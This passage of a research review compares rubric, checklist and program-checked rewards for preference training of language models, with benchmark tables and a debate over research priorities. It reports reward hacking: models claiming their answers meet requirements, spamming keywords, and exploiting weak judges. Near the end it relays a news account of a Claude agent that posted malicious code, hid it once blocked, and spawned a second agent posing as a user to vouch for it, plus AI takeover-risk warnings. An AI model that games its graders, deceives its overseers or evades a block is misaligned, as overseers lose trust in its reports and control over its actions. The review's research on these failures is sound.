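Developers can also write down what they want. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model revise its own answers according to a short list of principles, then has an AI judge compare answers using such principles. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

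People can read and correct written principles, but a fixed list may be too general to distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on labels from several sources. In one version, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated every answer on four fixed qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. In another, the same judge used a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. IFEval tests whether answers meet constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and InFoBench covers less mechanical requirements.

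| Source of the labels | IFEval, all constraints met | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Judge without criteria | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Judge with four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge with a checklist for each prompt | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The fixed qualities helped on InFoBench but did worse than the checklists on both tests. The checklists' advantage over ordinary reward models is less clear than the paper's title suggests. They beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench, which, like the checklists, breaks each instruction into separate requirements. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklists.

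A general principle was still useful alongside the checklists. In early runs with checklists alone, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so Viswanathan and colleagues added one requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. Both experiments use principles only to grade responses, so they don't test deliberative alignment, in which the model itself learns the principles.

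### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad c_i(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give an example about a girl with chills, double vision and pain at the corner of the eye. The original rubric has 20 points, including 3 for diagnosing a blood clot in a vein behind the eye, 3 for calling it an emergency and 1 for mentioning antibiotics. Two good answers both scored 18. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare them and refine the rubric. One new criterion gave credit for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. Under the refined rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

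Distinguishing between good answers matters because the exact solution weights answers exponentially by reward. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ then puts 63% of the trained model's probability on the top-scoring tenth of answers and less than 1% on the bottom half. Mistakes about the best answers therefore affect far more of what the model writes than mistakes about poor ones.

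Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO in every case, and GPT-4.1 provided both the rubrics and the reward models' preference labels. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the base model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
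| Reward model, also trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone were no better than reward models. Rubrics did better only when GPT-4.1 had first compared several strong answers to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 16 leading models. The reward models learned from fewer and less varied answers, so part of the gain may come from extra information rather than the rubric format. The baseline may also have been weak, because the reward models were versions of Llama while the policy was a Qwen model. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can produce much worse policies.

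The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues help separate the effect of a rubric's format from the effect of the information in it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. When trained with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, the model scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without the reference raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% with rubrics written by people. A rubric and a reference answer help about equally, and using both helps more. The study did not compare rubrics with a trained reward model.

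### How models exploit rubrics

Rubric rewards can be overoptimized like other rewards. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly in win rate and on benchmarks. Refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same rise and fall on tasks unlike the training data, and proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't keep optimizing the same rubric.

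A model can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

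With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge still gives credit for a criterion after researchers delete the text that earned it. Correcting such a mistake can change whether GRPO raises or lowers the answer's probability.

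A stronger judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained with the stronger judge against the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

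The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or for avoiding something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

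Adding up a rubric's points can also give the worse answer a higher score. In the original 20-point rubric, an answer with the wrong diagnosis could lose 3 points and score 17, while an answer with the correct diagnosis that omitted the disclaimer, the alternative diagnosis and the antibiotics would score 16. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation between criteria as a source of reward hacking and tests it by grouping criteria that must all hold, while keeping the criteria and the optimizer the same. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, because existing remedies such as dropout leave the faults in place.

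### Rewards checked by a program

A program can replace the judge when a task has an exact check, as in the maths and coding experiments described earlier. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied this to constraints that users add to their requests, such as a minimum word count or a word that must appear five times. They wrote 29 new types of constraint for training, each with a program to check it, and combined them with existing ones from IFEval. Their new benchmark, IFBench, uses 58 types that the model did not see in training.

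They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO and trained it with GRPO:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K, school-level maths | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The reward worked as intended, and the improvement carried over to new constraints. But the model had learned to put the constraints ahead of the request. When one prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain keywords, the model answered with a long list of those keywords in bold, repeated over and over. The program contained no error, because it was not designed to check whether the answer addressed the question.

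Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the damage by combining the program with an ordinary reward model. An answer that passed a check received a bonus if the reward model's score was above a threshold and a deduction if it was not. With this combined reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, so the model lost most of its improvement on unfamiliar constraints. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose model got worse at maths when trained on general requests alone, used the two kinds of reward in sequence. Training on tasks with exact checks and then on tasks without them, or the reverse, led to significant improvements.

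Checks on final answers have a similar weakness in mathematics. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a program that checks only the result gives the same reward for a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented steps.

Many tasks have no exact check. A program can count the words in a summary but can't determine whether the summary is fair. Most medical or personal advice is just as hard to check. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people use in practice are hard to check, and that some of their own seem contrived as a result. Program-checked rewards can therefore replace only part of preference training.

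### Whether the gain survives a different optimizer

Most of these studies use one algorithm, but Liu and Wang (2026) used both DPO and GRPO in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four rubric-based rewards, using each reward with both algorithms. Two of the rewards were versions of their own system, ReVeR, which writes its criteria from the prompt alone and can run a program to check things like word counts. The other two, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, judge by reading two answers side by side. Before this training, the model averaged 53.9 on tests of instruction following and general conversation.

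| Reward | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, with further training of the rubric writer | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Three of the four rewards improved the model under both algorithms. The fourth, Rubric-ARM, improved it by 1.6 points with DPO but worsened it by 2.1 with GRPO. The model trained on Rubric-ARM with GRPO learned to end its answers by saying that they met the requirements. It did so explicitly in 56 of 541 IFEval responses, compared with 1 for the starting model. Its score on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge grades, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, while its average accuracy on IFEval's constraints, which a program checks, fell from 77.0 to 73.8.

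DPO probably avoided this because it trained on eight answers per prompt from the starting model, which almost never made such claims. GRPO kept sampling from the model as it changed, so it could reinforce such a claim once one appeared. A developer who tested Rubric-ARM only with DPO would have missed the fault. Rubric-ARM also compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which makes it awkward to use with GRPO and may have contributed to the failure.

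With exact checks, the pattern is different. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and the same checking programs with both algorithms:

| Starting model and test | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation training, IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| After imitation training, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After earlier DPO, IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| After earlier DPO, IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

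GRPO gained more in every case, and with one starting model DPO lowered the IFEval score. The training data may explain part of the difference, because DPO learned from five other models' answers while GRPO used the model's own. Even so, much of the new reward's benefit appeared only with a suitable optimizer. In Liu and Wang's experiment, the same optimizer exposed a fault in the reward.

These two studies show that a result with one optimizer may not hold with another. But two studies that compare two algorithms each are too few to show how often a gain disappears when the optimizer changes.

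### Grading the new objective

An experiment that changes the objective still needs a measure of success, and that measure is usually another proxy. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the finished models to rule out disagreement between the labeller and the judge. As in the gold-model experiments, however, this design can't show where the judge's preferences are wrong.

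HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, but about 76% of its weight also goes to criteria that reward including something. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, even though the panel without a rubric preferred the starting model. The panel may also be wrong, since Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that its members could share faults with the judges they were checking.

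Building a new objective can also overfit its measure. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it when its rubric ranked the preferred answer first. Its average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its score for matching experts' rubrics on instruction-following prompts fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Generic qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The writer got no reward when two answers tied, so it learned to prefer criteria that separate answers over criteria that every good answer should meet.

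Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation. Rubrics improved on direct ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the improvement was at most 7%.

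## Arguments over where research effort should go

In many of the experiments described so far, changing the data or the source of the reward affected results more than changing the loss function did. The argument that researchers should therefore spend less time on optimizers and more on objectives has three premises: the specification gap is the largest of the three gaps, better optimizers don't narrow it, and more work on objectives would. Each premise is open to dispute, and none takes cost into account.

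### Whether the specification gap is the largest

The best evidence for a large specification gap comes from tasks with known answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained, and in Wang's study, the model solved fewer maths problems after training with a weak judge.

But these researchers chose settings in which the raters or judges would struggle, so their results don't show how large the gap is across everything people ask a deployed model. Measuring that would require the true reward, which nobody has for a quality such as tact. On tasks with exact checks, the optimizer can be the bigger problem, as it was with Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO.

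A defender of the premise can reply that the gap will grow as models take on work that people can't check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper, Davies and colleagues expect human feedback to be least reliable for models that surpass people.

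This reply makes a forecast instead of a claim about the largest gap today, and the forecast matters more for some systems than for others. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values is enough for highly autonomous systems, but accepts that one is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring. A program that sorts invoices, for example, may have a small specification gap and a real optimization problem.

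### Whether a better optimizer can narrow it

The second premise is true by definition, because the specification gap is measured with a perfect optimizer. An example from Casper and colleagues illustrates this. Raters always see that type A answers are worth 1. They recognize that type B answers are worth 10 in 40% of cases, but rate them 0 in the rest because they overlook their value. B's average rating is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons.

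The fitted reward is therefore 0.41 higher for A. If the reference model produces each type half the time, the average rating starts at 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, exact optimization raises A's share to 98%, and the average rating falls to 1.05.

One objection is that developers care about the finished model, not the specification gap. A cautious optimizer can offset part of that gap without narrowing it. For example, an algorithm that stopped when A reached 60% would leave the average at 2.2. But caution only limits the loss in this example, because training can only move the model towards A. It would have been best not to train at all.

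An optimizer can do better than that only with some information about where the reward is wrong. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Using G3PO requires knowing that its check of the final answer is more reliable than its learned score. Establishing these facts is research on the objective, even if an algorithm then uses them.

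### Whether more effort would narrow it

The third premise is the weakest. Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could fully overcome. Their list divides as follows:

| Stage of training | Tractable problems | Fundamental problems |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 |
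| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the language model | 4 | 2 |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the ten fundamental problems concern the feedback or the reward model. Supporters of work on objectives can take this to mean that the most serious problems are there, while critics can take it to mean that work there will achieve little. Counting the problems doesn't show which reading is right, since one problem may matter more than five others, and Casper and colleagues call the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems soft.

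Lambert and Calandra make a more practical version of the critic's point. They divide objective mismatch into three links: between the reward model and the policy, between the reward model and the final evaluation, and between the policy and the evaluation. They expect the first link to be the most tractable because it involves the most engineering. They consider the match between the reward and the model's intended use central, but say new challenges keep arising there as people find new uses for language models.

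Some critics doubt that any fixed objective could be good enough. Spizzirri combines three arguments for this view. First, records of what people chose can't establish what they ought to choose, since the same choice may express an ethical commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single reward can rank every outcome correctly. Third, AI systems change the circumstances for which their developers specified the values. For example, a developer might train a model to be transparent, defined as explaining its reasoning clearly. Once the model can write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the original objective can't distinguish them from faithful ones.

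Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that using AI systems may change the preferences people later use to judge those systems. Großmann also discusses a counterproposal by Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that values conflict and would align AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that someone then has to define a fair process.

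These arguments concern complete and lasting alignment, but research can be worth funding even if it only brings an improvement. A developer who reduces a specification gap from 20 points to 15 has made progress, even if nobody can reduce it to zero. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that every fixed objective must fail, and blames the decision to stop revising an objective rather than the use of one. Continually revising an objective is still work on objectives, so Spizzirri's argument gives no reason to favour optimizers. Großmann's argument partly supports political and institutional measures, which would complement technical work in both fields.

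Some of the tractable problems also seem to take few resources to study. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there had been no public research on how the wording of raters' instructions affects the trained model. An experiment on that question needs two sets of instructions and an ordinary training run for each.

### From effect size to return on effort

Even if all three premises hold, neither they nor the effect sizes from past experiments show how much a month of work on objectives would achieve. For example, someone who already uses the best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison can't gain the 6.3 points that separate it from the worst. When Djuhera and colleagues improved on the best existing dataset in their own study, they gained 1.1 to 2.5 points. Collecting more labels of the same kind may add little, given the steeply diminishing returns in Aouad and colleagues' scaling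 law.

A better guide to priorities is the expected return on a project:

$$\text{return} = \frac{\text{chance of success} \times \text{gain in true value} \times \text{chance that nobody else would deliver it}}{\text{cost}}$$

Here are two invented projects, assuming for now that nobody else is working on either:

| | New way of collecting judgements | Repair to the training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
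| Gain if it works | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance that it works | 20% | 60% |
| Expected gain | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Cost | 40 researcher-months | 3 researcher-months |
| Expected gain per researcher-month | 0.03 points | 0.30 points |

The new way of collecting judgements has four times the effect of the repair, but the repair has ten times the return. The repair loses that advantage if many other groups are working on it. If there is a 90% chance that one of them would deliver it anyway, its return falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the same as the new collection method's.

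The size of the optimization gap also limits the advantage. In case A from the start of the report, the gap was 5 points, so at 0.9 points per repair, five or six repairs would close it after about 17 researcher-months. Further work on the algorithm would then gain nothing, and the new way of collecting judgements would be the better use of effort. In case B, even the first such repair would do harm.

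Based mainly on effect sizes, Li advises the field to put less effort into new loss functions and more into understanding how algorithms interact with model size and task. Li compares DPO's variants to those of generative adversarial networks, an older method of generating images, where a controlled study found that most variants did not significantly outperform the original. Li also says that better data would bring larger returns than new losses, but the experiments didn't vary data quality.

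Li's practical advice isn't fully consistent. Li first recommends ordinary DPO because no variant improves on it, then recommends SimPO over it for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

The study's budget also weakens its case against new losses. By Li's estimate, the computing for all 240 or so training runs cost about $705. At that price, even a small chance of a small improvement may be worth pursuing, although the estimate leaves out the researcher's time. Li's results also show that a larger effect can bring a lower return. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best online method scored 3.6 points higher than imitation training but used about ten times as many GPU-hours for each point gained over the starting model. Those GPU-hours were spent running a method rather than inventing one, but a developer has to pay for both.

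### The case for working on optimizers

A good objective doesn't help if training fails to optimize it. Pyatkin and colleagues' program-checked reward worked well with GRPO, but further DPO with the same reward lowered the IFEval score. Someone who had tried only DPO might have abandoned the reward.

Casper and colleagues describe reward models as generally difficult to test. Since the true reward is usually unknown, researchers judge a reward model by training a policy on it and examining the policy's answers. The result then depends on the algorithm, network and training settings as well as the reward model. Human approval is usually both the training signal and the test, so a better optimizer would remove only part of the difficulty.

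An unstable optimizer also means that these tests need more training runs. Suppose a new objective is really 1 point better than the old one, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this. In Li's experiment, DPO's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the researcher would need about 80 runs for each objective. ORPO's standard deviation was 0.6, which would reduce the number to about seven. The bug in Li's software makes both standard deviations doubtful, but for any optimizer, halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs needed to about a quarter. This benefit doesn't appear in the optimizer's own benchmark score.

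Cheaper methods also let more groups take part in the research. A university laboratory that can't afford to run PPO at a useful scale can still use DPO to test whether new instructions for raters reduce flattery. Proposals for supervising more capable models, such as having AI systems help the raters, often involve training on expensive judgements, so they need an algorithm that works and doesn't waste labels.

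DPO has a disadvantage for this purpose, however, because it merges the reward model with the policy. Lambert and Calandra point out that this makes it harder to design research on each separately. A group that uses only DPO has no separate reward model to inspect or replace.

These arguments support work on reliable, efficient optimizers, but give little support to developing more DPO variants that are neither. In 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that some prominent colleagues considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". He recommended going deeper on fewer algorithms and datasets, and expected work on datasets to distinguish the best academic and open-source groups. Lambert and Calandra had also asked for better reward models, data, evaluation and optimizers together. They called high-quality datasets a bottleneck because they are expensive to acquire.

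Some problems can persist even with a better objective and a better optimizer. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that a model can behave badly after deployment even if every reward in training was correct. If two goals always coincide in training, researchers can't tell from the rewards which one the model has learned. In one scenario they cite, a model learns to pursue the process that assigns rewards instead of the intended goal.

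### Whether stronger optimizers are dangerous

Some researchers worry that better optimizers do harm by making models more capable and by pushing them harder to exploit any flaw in the reward. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in several simulated environments where more capable agents were more likely to hack the reward. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect with the two language models they compared.

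Work on optimizers for preference training is hard to separate from work on capabilities. The online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used to improve general answers also made the model better at maths when a program supplied the reward. Work on better objectives is just as hard to separate, since training a model with a more reliable check of whether programs work makes it better at programming. Holding back basic methods also has a drawback, because researchers can't study how a method fails until somebody has made it work.

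Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much stronger warning in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Field paraphrases Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, as saying that RLHF is a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores rather than for wanting to help. Field adds that models are learning to game the grading.

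Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When the human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. This is a serious failure, but the account doesn't show whether a flawed training reward caused it.

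Christiano also wants AI companies to halt work on algorithms. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now". He means algorithms in general, of which preference optimizers are a small part, and his reason has little to do with overoptimization. Patel (2026), who interviewed him, writes in *Paul Christiano* that he wants companies to pause until they can secure their models and research secrets, because if someone stole a very powerful system, its developers could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

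Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control. His position therefore supports near-term work on objectives without treating it as a solution. Casper and colleagues took a similar view in 2023, recommending combining several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way instead of relying heavily on RLHF.

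### How effort is divided now

Research agendas tend to include both kinds of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement, has a chapter on building trustworthy systems that begins with specification, described as "defining the system's purpose", and then turns to design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this order and follows design with verification, or assessing whether the system works as specified. The headings separate these tasks but don't rank them. One reason to take specification seriously, according to a summary in The Decoder, is that even simple errors in stating a goal can lead to reward hacking, deception or power-seeking.

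How much a new researcher can add on either side depends partly on how many people already work there, which the available figures show only roughly. TRL, a popular open-source training library, already had seven loss functions for DPO when Lambert wrote in 2024. Li's March 2026 software implements 51 training algorithms. Lambert and Calandra thought that few resources went into studying the best reward models, but gave no numbers. Lambert also wrote that most leading laboratories give post-training, which includes preference training, about half as much computing power as pretraining, but that figure doesn't separate optimizers from objectives.

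Counting loss functions doesn't measure how many people or how much money went into them. One researcher can add a loss in an afternoon, while a new set of expert judgements may take a team months. Comparing the effort that goes into optimizers and objectives would require counting papers, staff or spending on both. It would also require a rule for work that belongs to both, such as the sign estimator, which changes the objective by changing the loss.
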